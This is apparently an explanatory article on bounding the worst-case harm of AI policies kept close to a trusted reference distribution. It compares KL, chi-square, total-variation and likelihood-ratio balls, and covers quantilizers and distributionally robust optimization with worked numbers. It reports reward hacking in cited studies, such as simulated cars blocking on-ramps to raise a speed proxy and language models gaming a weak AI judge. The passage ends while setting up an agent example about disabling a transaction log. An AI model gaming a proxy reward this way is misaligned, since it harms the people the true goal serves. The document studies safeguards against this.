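# Worst-case harm guarantees for AI policies kept close to a trusted reference distribution

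## A policy, a trusted reference and a cost nobody can specify

An AI system that acts in the world or writes text follows a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action or whole output in a given situation. Designers usually create a policy by choosing a numerical score and training the system until the score is high. The score is nearly always an approximation of what they want, and it omits some harms because nobody thought of them or knew how to measure them. One family of safeguards leaves the score unchanged but requires the policy to stay statistically close to a source of behaviour that people already trust, such as human workers or an earlier model with a good record. The hope is that if the trusted source seldom does terrible things, a system close to it will seldom do them either. How well this works in the worst case depends heavily on the definition of "close".

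Researchers call the score a proxy reward, and they call it reward hacking when a system raises the proxy in ways that don't help the real goal, or that damage it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a simulated road where a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among a larger number of human drivers. The goal is to keep total commute time low, and the proxy is average vehicle speed. This is a sensible choice because, among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic already on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still. The median trained policy scored about −57,400 on the true measure (commute time with a minus sign), compared with −2,280 for a model of ordinary human driving.

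Speed was a good proxy for commute time under the driving behaviour its designers had in mind. It failed because training moved the cars into situations that human drivers almost never create, where speed no longer tracked commute time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually choose proxies this way, by imagining some distribution of behaviour and picking a score that tracks the goal under that distribution.

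Language models have the same weak point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model is then trained to raise its predicted score. The predictor was trained only on the kind of answer the earlier model tended to write. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the main purpose of keeping the policy near that earlier model is to limit the damage from the predictor's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives another reason, that the earlier model is already fluent, tends to follow instructions and has learned what a reasonable response looks like.

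The trusted distribution can also be based on human behavior. Quantilizers are systems that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, suggests using actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

Q is this reference distribution, P is the policy, and C is the cost, meaning the harm an action does. The designer does not know C, which is never negative.

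### Training with a KL penalty

The usual way to hold a language model near its reference is to charge it for distance. Training maximises

E_P[r] − β · KL(P‖Q)

where E_P[r] is the average proxy reward under the policy and β is a positive number that sets the price. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages over the policy's own actions the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each action than the reference does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes this penalty as ubiquitous in the reinforcement learning of language models. That is a little too strong by now. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains reasoning models against rule-based rewards, mostly sets β to zero and cites other recent work for the choice.

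The penalised problem has an exact solution:

P(a) = Q(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Call the right-hand side T(a). Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β·log(T(a)/Q(a)) + β·log Z, and putting that into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(P‖T). The first term does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when P equals T, so T is the unique optimum. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and judges that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. It also has a Bayesian reading, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL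 Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out: Q plays the part of a prior belief, and exp(r/β) the part of the evidence that updates it.

A small example with invented numbers shows how behaviour depends on β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference. A car approaches a busy merge. Human drivers in its position, who serve as the reference, merge at once 90% of the time, wait for a gap 9% of the time, and stop and block the ramp 1% of the time. The proxy reward, speed on the highway, gives these actions 0, 1 and 2 points. The optimal policy blocks the ramp 6% of the time with β = 1, 26% with β = 0.5, and 84% with β = 0.25. Modest changes in β produce large changes in behaviour because the policy depends exponentially on the reward divided by β.

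A KL penalty also acts as a limit on divergence. Suppose the optimal policy for some β has a KL divergence of d from Q. Then no policy with divergence d or less has a higher proxy reward, since any such policy would also score higher on the penalised objective. The set of all policies within a chosen divergence of Q is called a divergence ball, and lowering β means optimising over a larger one. As Kwa and colleagues note, engineers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

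Because the formula multiplies Q, an action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability under the policy, whatever its reward. This protection rarely applies to language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that they usually give every token some probability, so a whole response can be extremely unlikely but still possible. In practice, training only approximates T, because nobody can enumerate all possible responses. Instead, it samples some, scores them and updates the model step by step.

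### Likelihood ratios and the divergences built from them

Every measure of closeness in this subject starts from the likelihood ratio, P(a)/Q(a), which is how many times as probable an action is under the policy as under the reference. The measures differ in how they reduce these ratios to one number.

A policy for the same merge might merge at once 50% of the time, wait 40% of the time and block the ramp 10% of the time. Its ratios are then 0.56, 4.44 and 10. The crudest summary is the largest ratio, 10, and a designer who uses this summary sets a cap on the ratio.

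The chi-square divergence is the variance of the ratio under the reference, Q. The ratio always averages 1 under Q, so its variance is the average of (ratio − 1)² under Q. Here that is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 11.86 + 0.01 × 81 = 2.06. The chi-square divergence also equals the average ratio under P, minus one.

KL averages the logarithms of the ratios, weighted by P, which gives 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.4 × 1.49 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The logarithm compresses extreme ratios, so an action 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference has a logarithm of 4.6, only double that of an action 10 times more likely.

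The order of the arguments matters. Both divergences are infinite if the policy ever does something the reference never does, but KL taken the other way round, of Q relative to P, can stay finite. For example, it is just 0.69 nats for a policy that follows Q half the time and otherwise takes an action Q never takes. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, accordingly treat the two directions as giving different sets.

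All three measures correspond to Rényi divergences of different orders. For an order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1). Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + chi-square), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. They also prove that the divergence never decreases as the order increases. For the policy above, the three values are 0.53, 1.12 and 2.30. If a designer penalises Rényi divergence of order 1, the best policy is the exponential formula above; at infinite order it is a quantilizer, as jessicata (2016) observed in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (jessicata is Taylor's name on the AI Alignment Forum).

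| Policy | Merge | Wait | Block | Largest ratio | Chi-square | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy in the text | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 10 | 2.06 | 0.53 |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 25.9 | 6.99 | 0.92 |
| Reference without merging | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10 | 9.00 | 2.30 |
| Blocks half the time | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 50 | 24.25 | 1.61 |

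The balls are nested because the divergences rise with the order. If no ratio exceeds 10, the average ratio under P is at most 10, so chi-square is at most 9. Every policy under a cap of 10 therefore lies in the chi-square ball of radius 9. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so every policy in that ball also lies in the KL ball of radius ln(1 + 9) = 2.30 nats.

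These bounds cannot be tightened, because the fourth policy in the table, which follows the reference but never merges at once, meets all three limits exactly. This follows from a general result in Van Erven and Harremoës. If a reference is conditioned on a set of actions, the Rényi divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is the negative logarithm of the set's probability at every order.

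The containment holds in only one direction. The KL-penalised policy is well inside the chi-square ball but exceeds the cap, and the policy that blocks half the time is inside only the KL ball. The containment also doesn't hold for every choice of radii. A policy that raises one action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand has a ratio of 1,000 and a chi-square of about 1, but its KL is 0.006 nats, so it fits in a seemingly tiny KL ball.

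### Who picks the worst case

Tools for finding the worst member of such a ball come from operations research. A newsagent has to order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Stochastic programming, the older approach, takes the distribution of demand as known and minimises the expected loss. Robust optimization drops probabilities and prepares for the worst demand in some range, which can make for very timid orders. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the subject of Kuhn and colleagues' survey, lies between them. The newsagent considers a set of possible demand distributions and picks the order with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them:

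min over x, max over P in the ball, of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

where x is the order and Z the demand. The idea goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of exactly this problem. Its use with balls around a reference distribution, typically the record of past data, dates from the 2010s. The field calls the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem", as though nature chose the demand distribution out of spite.

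The inner problem stays the same when applied to AI, but Q is now trusted behaviour instead of past demand, and the members of the ball are policies the system might end up following. The loss is C, and the quantity of interest is the largest E_P[C] over the ball. The optimizer, rather than nature, now selects P. Training does not aim at harm, since it raises r and does not use C. But the designer does not know how r and C relate, and a bound on the worst policy in the ball holds for whichever policy in the ball training finds.

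The AI setting is easier than the newsagent's in one respect, because a designer who can compute P(a)/Q(a) can, at least in principle, keep the policy inside the ball. The newsagent can never be sure that tomorrow's demand follows a distribution inside it. The AI setting is harder in another respect, because the radius has to stay large enough for the system to be useful. Statisticians shrink the ball as data accumulate, until only the reference is left, but a designer who did that would end up with a system that merely copies Q.

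"Worst case" also covers two separate questions, and people often run them together.

Suppose first that the designer knows how costs are distributed under Q, say from insurers' records of what human drivers do, and wants to find the worst policy in the ball. Let the average cost under Q be 1 per decision. If all of that cost comes from blocked ramps, at 100 per blockage, the worst policy under a ratio cap of 10 costs 10 per decision. The worst policy costs 31 in the chi-square ball of radius 9 and 64 in the KL ball of radius 2.30. If all the cost instead comes from waiting, at 11.1 per wait, with the average under Q still 1, the worst cases are 10 under the ratio cap, 10.5 in the chi-square ball and 11 in the KL ball. The choice of divergence therefore makes a large difference when harm is rare and severe, but little when it is common and mild.

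Suppose instead that the policy P is already fixed, and the designer knows nothing about the cost except that its average under Q is small. Since E_P[C] equals the average under Q of (P/Q)·C, the worst cost function puts all the harm on the action with the largest ratio P/Q. The expected harm is then that ratio times the reference's average, regardless of the KL. In the table, the policy that never merges has a KL of 2.30 and can do at most ten times the reference's harm. The policy that blocks half the time has a lower KL, 1.61, but can do fifty times the reference's harm. This worst-case analysis is better suited to harms nobody specified, because there are no loss data on them.

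If the unknown cost must satisfy further conditions, the guarantee can use chi-square instead of the largest ratio. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sets up a contest between a policy and an adversary who picks the true reward, subject to a given mean and variance under the reference and a given correlation with the proxy. The paper calls this problem standard DRO and acknowledges that the conditions impose no limit where the reference never goes, so the adversary can make the reward there as bad as it likes. KL penalties have a similar guarantee. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a penalty amounts to hedging against an adversary who can alter the reward only within a limited set of changes. Whether real harms fall within that set is an empirical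 question.

### What a ball allows and what it rules out

A ball can be too hackable or too conservative. Its hackability is how much harm an optimizer can cause while staying inside it, and its conservatism is how much useful improvement over the reference it rules out. Both terms are used differently elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if fully optimizing it leaves true reward below the base policy's, so their definition describes the score and involves no ball. In DRO, a large ball is the conservative choice because it makes the decision-maker prepare for more, whereas for AI policies a small ball is the conservative choice because it leaves the system little room to improve on Q.

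Both failures occur in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a weak AI judge, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The experiment covered only one judge and one base model, and a penalty weight doesn't set a fixed limit on divergence from the reference, so a heavier penalty might still have worked. But the result does show that a KL penalty can have no visible benefit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and looks for a way to keep the proxy accurate without one.

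Whatever the divergence or radius, the policy's harm is bounded only relative to the harm Q does. A policy identical to Q has zero divergence on every measure and does exactly as much harm as Q. Taylor's result for quantilizers, as MIRI summarises it, also bounds harm relative to the reference. A system that samples from the top tenth of the reference has at most ten times its expected cost, and one that samples from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times. If human operators cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a ratio cap of 10 limits the system to once in a hundred thousand, but if they cause it once in a thousand, the same cap allows once in a hundred. The guarantee is equally rigorous in both cases. When Q is a model trained to imitate people, the rate at which Q causes the disaster is also an estimate.

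## What each divergence ball guarantees mathematically

For each ball there is a formula for the harm its worst member can do, and all the formulas start from one identity. Write L for the likelihood ratio P(a)/Q(a). Then

E_P[C] = E_Q[L · C]

Finding the worst policy in a ball means maximizing the right-hand side over nonnegative ratios that average 1 under Q and keep the policy inside the ball.

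Suppose the reference causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions. Let C be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the probability of catastrophe. The three nested balls from before allow a ratio of at most 10, a chi-square divergence of at most 9, and a KL divergence of at most 2.30 nats. The worst policy under the ratio cap causes the catastrophe with probability 0.00001. For the worst policy in the chi-square ball, the probability is about 0.003, and for the worst in the KL ball it is about 0.20.

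### A ratio cap and the worst fraction of cases

Suppose a policy may give no action more than 1/q times its reference probability, where q is a fraction such as one tenth. To do the most harm under this cap, a policy would raise the most harmful action to the limit, then the next most harmful, until the probabilities added up to one. This happens once the chosen actions make up a fraction q of the reference. The worst policy is therefore the reference restricted to its most harmful fraction q, and its expected harm is the average harm over that fraction.

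Finance has a name for this average, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, make the connection between the ratio cap and CVaR while comparing divergences for use in finance and insurance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise it for a portfolio of investments. The method rests on a formula that Uryasev (2024), in *Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, writes in essentially this form:

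CVaR = min over c of  c + E_Q[max(C − c, 0)] / q

No policy under the cap can do worse than the greedy policy described above. For any threshold c, a cost is at most c plus its excess over c, so E_P[C] is at most c + E_P[max(C − c, 0)]. Since no ratio exceeds 1/q, the policy's average excess is at most 1/q times the reference's. The resulting bound is tightest when c is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction, and for that c both inequalities are equalities under the greedy policy.

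The edge can fall within a single outcome. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers this case. In the earlier merge example, 90% of human drivers merge at once, 9% wait and 1% block the ramp. The invented costs of these actions are 0.5, 2 and 50. Under a cap of 20, the worst twentieth of the reference contains all of the blocking and four of the nine percentage points of waiting. Its average cost is (1 × 50 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 11.6. The formula with c = 2 gives the same result: 2 + 0.01 × 48 / 0.05 = 11.6.

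Setting c = 0 gives a cruder bound that uses nothing except the mean:

E_P[C] ≤ E_Q[C] / q

For the merge this is 20 × 1.13 = 22.6, nearly double the true worst case, because it lets the policy multiply the cost of every action by 20 at once. The two agree when harmful actions make up no more than a fraction q of the reference and everything else costs nothing. The catastrophe fits that description, so the cap of 10 lets its probability rise to exactly 10 × 0.000001. (A quantilizer uses the same greedy construction, with the proxy reward in place of the cost.)

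### Chi-square and the variance of the cost

A chi-square ball of radius r limits the variance of L under the reference to r. Because L averages 1, the extra cost the policy incurs over the reference is a covariance:

E_P[C] − E_Q[C] = E_Q[(L − 1) · (C − E_Q[C])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of L is at most √r, which gives

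E_P[C] ≤ E_Q[C] + √(r · Var_Q[C])

Kuhn and colleagues also prove that, for any P, the chi-square divergence equals the largest value of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])² / Var_Q[f] over all bounded functions f. So chi-square is the smallest number that makes a bound of this kind hold for every bounded cost, and improving the bound requires knowing more about the cost than its mean and variance.

The bound is exact when a policy can make L rise in a straight line with the cost:

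L = 1 + √(r / Var_Q[C]) · (C − E_Q[C])

This line gives the lowest-cost actions the lowest ratios, and a ratio can't be negative, so a policy attains the bound only if no action has a cost below E_Q[C] − √(Var_Q[C] / r). The catastrophe meets this condition because its cost has a mean of 0.000001 and a standard deviation of about 0.001, which makes the threshold negative, and no cost lies below it. With r = 9, the worst-case probability is 0.000001 + 3 × 0.001 = 0.003001, about 3,000 times the reference's rate.

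The condition fails for common harms. If the reference causes some harm in a fifth of decisions, the formula allows the policy an impossible probability of 1.4. The exact worst case comes from the same threshold argument as for CVaR. The policy's average excess over c is E_Q[L · max(C − c, 0)], and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds it by the root mean square of L, at most √(1 + r), times the root mean square of the excess:

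worst case = min over c of  c + √(1 + r) · √(E_Q[max(C − c, 0)²])

For the harm with probability one fifth, c = 1 gives the correct answer, 1. This formula uses the root mean square of the excess where the CVaR formula uses the average, so it gives large losses more weight.

Research on language models already uses balls like this. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) defines an expert close enough to a base model for that model to imitate as the best-scoring policy within a fixed chi-square divergence of the base model. It uses chi-square rather than KL for simplicity.

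### KL and the exponential moment

The bound for a KL ball comes from the same algebra as the formula for the KL-penalised policy. Take a positive number t and define a distribution T that multiplies each reference probability by exp(tC) and then rescales so the total is one. For any policy P,

KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q) − t · E_P[C] + log E_Q[exp(tC)]

The left side is never negative. Rearranging, and using the fact that KL(P‖Q) is at most r, gives a bound for every t, and the designer can pick the t that makes it smallest:

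E_P[C] ≤ min over t > 0 of  (r + log E_Q[exp(tC)]) / t

Kuhn and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). If some t puts T exactly on the boundary of the ball, T attains the bound. So the worst policy in a KL ball has the same form as a policy produced by KL-penalised training, with the cost in place of the reward and t in place of 1/β. If the proxy used in that training happened to measure harm, training would produce this worst policy.

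For the catastrophe and r = 2.30, the best t is 12.45. The worst policy multiplies the catastrophe's probability by about 203,000, to 0.203, and every other action's by 0.797. It stays within the ball because the divergence depends on the logarithm of each factor, and the logarithm of 203,000 is only 12.2. Weighted by the policy's 0.203 probability of catastrophe, that logarithm adds 2.48 nats. The lower probabilities of the other actions subtract 0.18, leaving 2.30.

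In risk management, this bound is called the entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in work published in 2012. When r = log(1/q), it is at least the CVaR over the worst fraction q, because the KL ball of that radius contains every policy that gives no outcome more than 1/q times its reference probability. Peng, Malandii and Uryasev (2024) place it and the worst cases over other divergence balls in a wider family of risk measures.

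Hu and Hong, whose 2013 work Kuhn and colleagues describe, showed that requiring an event to have probability at most α under every distribution in a KL ball is equivalent to requiring it to have at most some smaller probability under the reference alone. Suppose a designer wants every policy in the ball to keep the probability of a catastrophe below 1%. Under a ratio cap of 10, the reference must cause it less than once in a thousand decisions. In the chi-square ball of radius 9, the limit is about once in 90,000. In the KL ball of radius 2.30, it is about once in 10^102, which no amount of testing or care could establish, so a KL constraint alone can't deliver a 1% guarantee at this radius, however good the reference is.

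### Total variation

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is the easiest of these measures to interpret, and it offers little protection against rare catastrophes. A policy within distance ρ of the reference can raise any event's probability by ρ, whether the event started at one in ten or one in a million. If no cost exceeds M,

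E_P[C] ≤ E_Q[C] + ρ · M

and if costs have no upper limit, neither does the worst case. The policy can move probability ρ onto actions as costly as it likes.

The exact worst case, for policies that do only things the reference sometimes does, is a mixture of CVaR and the largest cost, as Kuhn and colleagues report. The policy drops the cheapest fraction ρ of the reference's behaviour and spends the freed probability on the single worst action:

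(1 − ρ) · (average cost over the worst fraction 1 − ρ) + ρ · (largest cost under Q)

Unlike KL and chi-square, total variation stays finite when the policy does something the reference never does. The formula must therefore use the largest cost over every action the system could take, unless the designer separately rules out actions the reference never takes.

A total variation ball must have a radius of at least 0.9 to contain every policy that satisfies a ratio cap of 10. Within that ball, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference could reach a probability of 0.900001. Even a radius of 0.01 allows its probability to grow about ten-thousandfold.

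Total variation is useful when costs are bounded and the harm is an ordinary loss of quality. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL limit into a limit on total variation, which is at most √(KL/2), but the resulting bound on rare events is much looser than the one KL gives directly. At a KL of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the catastrophe a probability of 0.1, while the exact KL formula allows 0.0029. At 2.30 nats, the inequality limits total variation to 1.07, which adds no constraint because total variation never exceeds 1.

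### How the guarantees scale with rarity

The gap between the balls widens as the catastrophe gets rarer. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the general rates for chi-square and KL as a step toward a result about training on successful attempts. Lemma 4.6 covers one rare action with reference probability d and k ordinary actions that share the rest equally. For a fixed divergence limit, the highest probability a policy can give the rare action as d shrinks is proportional to √d for chi-square and to 1/log(1/d) for KL. The constants depend on the divergence limit but not on k.

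The chi-square bound follows from the rare action's own contribution to the divergence. If the policy takes the action with probability p, that contribution is (p − d)²/d. It can't exceed the limit r, so p is at most d + √(rd). Russo then builds a policy that nearly reaches this value, which shows that the rate can't be improved.

For KL, he first merges all the ordinary actions into one. This never increases the divergence and leaves a problem with two outcomes:

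KL = p · log(p/d) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − d))

If p stayed above some fixed value as d shrank, the first term would grow without limit. So p must tend to zero, but it can do so slowly. Once p is small, the divergence is close to p · log(1/d), so the largest permitted p is close to r/log(1/d). This approximation is rough at practical values of d. When d is one in a million, it gives 0.167, while the exact figure is 0.203.

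A ratio cap needs no lemma, because p is at most d/q, which is linear in d. Solving the exact equations gives these worst-case probabilities:

| Reference probability | Ratio cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 0.0030 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0000001 | 0.00030 | 0.15 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000000001 | 0.000003 | 0.095 |

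Reducing the reference's probability of harm from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the worst case by a factor of a million under the cap, a thousand in the chi-square ball, and roughly two in the KL ball.

The rates also determine what a designer can guarantee from past data. Suppose people have made 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe. A standard rule of thumb says the true rate is then below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Given that rate, the cap of 10 guarantees that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.0003, compared with 0.016 for the chi-square ball and 0.28 for the KL ball. Plugging the raw data into the formulas would be a serious mistake, because with no catastrophe in the sample, the estimated mean and variance of the cost are both zero, and so is every bound. Nothing in the KL calculation would reveal the error. But at t = 12.45, a one-in-a-million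 event adds about 0.25 to an exponential average that would otherwise be 1.

The ratio cap guarantees that the one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 100,000. To get the same guarantee, a designer would have to shrink the KL ball's radius from 2.30 nats to 0.000014, or the chi-square ball's radius from 9 to 0.000081.

Statistical work on DRO uses balls much smaller than 2.30 nats, with a radius that reflects how far a sample might be from the true distribution. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the usual method. For KL, r is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution divided by twice the sample size. With three possible outcomes, a thousand observations and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.003 nats. Even in that ball, a one-in-a-million event can become about 560 times as likely.

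### Why each ball needs a different moment

Each bound requires a different quantity to be finite under the reference distribution. For the ratio cap it is the mean of the cost C, for chi-square it is the variance of C, and for KL it is the mean of exp(tC) for some positive t. All three conditions follow from one general formula.

All these divergences have the form E_Q[φ(L)], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For chi-square, φ(s) = (s − 1)². For KL, φ(s) = s·log s − s + 1. A ratio cap also has this form, with φ equal to zero up to 1/q and infinite beyond it. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues introduced such balls to DRO in 2013 for references with finitely many outcomes, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Shapiro extended the theory to general references in 2017.

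To bound the worst case, put a price λ on divergence and a price c on total probability. For any policy in the ball,

E_Q[L · C] ≤ c + λr + E_Q[L · (C − c) − λφ(L)]

because L averages 1 and E_Q[φ(L)] is at most r. Now let each action's ratio take whatever value makes the last bracket largest. Write φ*(y) for the largest value of y·s − φ(s) over all ratios s, which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of φ. Then

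E_P[C] ≤ min over c and λ ≥ 0 of  c + λr + E_Q[λ · φ*((C − c)/λ)]

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this is an equality for any positive radius, under mild conditions that all the balls here meet. A search over two numbers can therefore replace the search over every policy in the ball.

The conjugate φ* determines how much weight a large harm gets. It grows linearly for the ratio cap, where the formula becomes Rockafellar and Uryasev's, quadratically for chi-square, and exponentially for KL. φ* grows faster when φ grows more slowly. KL penalizes very large ratios only lightly, so a policy can multiply the probability of very harmful actions. The worst-case expected harm is therefore finite only if the reference's probability of those actions falls exponentially fast as the harm increases.

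### When the worst case is infinite

Many realistic harms do not meet the requirement for KL. Losses from accidents, epidemics and financial crashes often have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme loss falls more slowly than any exponential. The simplest model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that the cost C exceeds x is x^(−α) for x above 1. Smaller values of α, the tail index, mean heavier tails. With α = 3 the cost has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. With α = 1.5 the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. In both cases, exp(tC) has an infinite average for every positive t.

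For comparison, the table below includes a cost with an exponential distribution, which counts as light-tailed.

| Cost under the reference | Mean | Worst case, ratio cap 10 | Worst case, chi-square 9 | Worst case, KL 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 4.89 |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 1.5 | 3.23 | 4.07 | infinite |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 3 | 13.9 | infinite | infinite |

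The choice of divergence hardly matters when the harm has an exponential tail, but it can determine whether any guarantee exists when the tail is a power law.

The infinities arise because a policy can move a small probability onto ever more harmful actions while staying within the KL limit. Suppose the policy copies the reference except that it moves probability p onto actions with harm above x. With a tail index of 3, the reference has a mean harm of 1.5 and takes such actions with probability x^(−3), and their average harm is 1.5x. The KL divergence is roughly p · log(p·x³), which for fixed p grows only with the logarithm of x. Under a fixed KL limit, p therefore shrinks slowly as x increases, and the expected harm from these actions, 1.5·p·x, grows almost as fast as x. For example, a limit of 0.01 nats allows p = 0.00031 when x is a million, which gives an expected harm of about 460.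 When x is a billion, it allows p = 0.00019, and the expected harm is about 285,000.

The same shift of probability p to harm level x increases chi-square divergence much more, by about p²·x³ when the reference's tail index is 3. The largest allowed p then falls like x^(−1.5) and the extra harm like x^(−0.5), so shifting probability to more extreme harms doesn't raise the worst case. With a tail index of 1.5, the increase is only about p²·x^1.5 and the extra harm can grow like x^0.25, so a chi-square limit doesn't bound the worst case either. Under a ratio cap of ten, the policy's tail probability is at most ten times the reference's, so the worst-case expected harm is finite whenever the reference's mean harm is.

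Studies of heavy-tailed models describe the same effect in terms of the tails a ball contains. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds that the worst tail in a chi-square ball has half the reference's tail index. The worst tail therefore has index 1.5 and a finite mean when the reference has index 3, but index 0.75 and an infinite mean when the reference has index 1.5. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) reports that a ball of any radius around a power law contains a heavier power law if the ball is built from divergences of this kind.

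Shrinking the radius of a KL ball doesn't help either. Kruse and colleagues prove that if any distribution at a finite divergence from the reference has a heavier tail, then some distributions arbitrarily close to the reference have essentially that heavier tail. So every KL ball around a reference with heavier-than-exponential tails, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. This applies to lognormal costs as well as power laws, even though the lognormal has finite variance and a chi-square ball around it has a finite worst case. The failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart has the same mathematical source.

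No real harm is infinite, because a language model has finitely many possible outputs of a given length and there is a limit to how much damage anything can do. This makes every worst case finite, but the KL figure then depends mostly on where the limit is. Capping the Pareto cost with index 3 at a million lowers the worst case in the KL ball of radius 2.30 from infinity to above 61,000. The chi-square worst case stays at about 4.07 for any large cap. Kruse and colleagues similarly complain that the level of truncation in financial models "always remains somewhat arbitrary".

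Their overall verdict on the divergences differs from the one that suits AI policies because they want a ball to include every model of losses that might plausibly be true. For lognormal losses, they find KL too permissive and chi-square too restrictive, since a chi-square ball leaves out power laws that the data can't exclude, and they design new divergences that sit in between. Leaving out heavy tails is a defect for a risk manager, because real losses may have them anyway, but a designer who controls the policy uses the ball precisely to exclude heavier tails.

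The last column of the table below gives each ball's guarantee for the one-in-a-million catastrophe. For total variation, we use a radius of 0.9, the smallest that contains every policy satisfying a ratio cap of 10.

| Ball | Knowledge of the cost under Q | Bound on expected cost | Worst-case probability and amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 1/q | Finite mean | CVaR of the worst fraction q, at most E_Q[C]/q | 0.00001 (10 times) |
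| Chi-square at most r | Finite mean and variance | E_Q[C] + √(r · Var_Q[C]) | 0.0030 (3,000 times) |
| KL at most r | Finite E_Q[exp(tC)] for some t > 0 | min over t > 0 of (r + log E_Q[exp(tC)])/t | 0.20 (203,000 times) |
| Total variation at most ρ | Mean and an upper limit M on any cost | E_Q[C] + ρ · M | 0.90 (900,000 times) |

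## The case for capping the likelihood ratio

The chi-square and KL bounds require knowing the cost's variance or its tail, which people rarely know for a harm nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, Ryan Carey and Vanessa Kosoy make the weaker assumption that the cost is never negative and its average under the reference is small. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which concerns sequential decisions, assumes that this average is at most 1.

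*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) motivates the assumption by describing a good teacher, who leaves things out of the instructions but should get them right when demonstrating the task. For example, someone who asks for higher profits may forget to add "without fraud", but an honest manager's own record contains very little fraud.

When the designer knows only the average harm under the reference distribution, a policy's worst-case harm depends on its largest likelihood ratio. The natural rule is therefore to cap that ratio, and the quantilizer is the policy that earns the most proxy reward under the cap.

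### The quantilizer

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected proxy reward and goes down the list until it has covered a fraction q of the reference's probability. Actions above the cutoff get 1/q times their reference probability, the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, and actions below the cutoff get zero. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference. As q approaches 0, it becomes an optimizer restricted to actions the reference sometimes takes.

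Suppose an AI agent has to speed up a slow database query. The reference distribution is what human engineers would do, and the proxy reward is the gain in speed, scored from 0 to 10. Switching off the transaction log gives the largest gain, but a crash could then destroy customers' data, a risk the proxy does not measure. All the numbers are invented.

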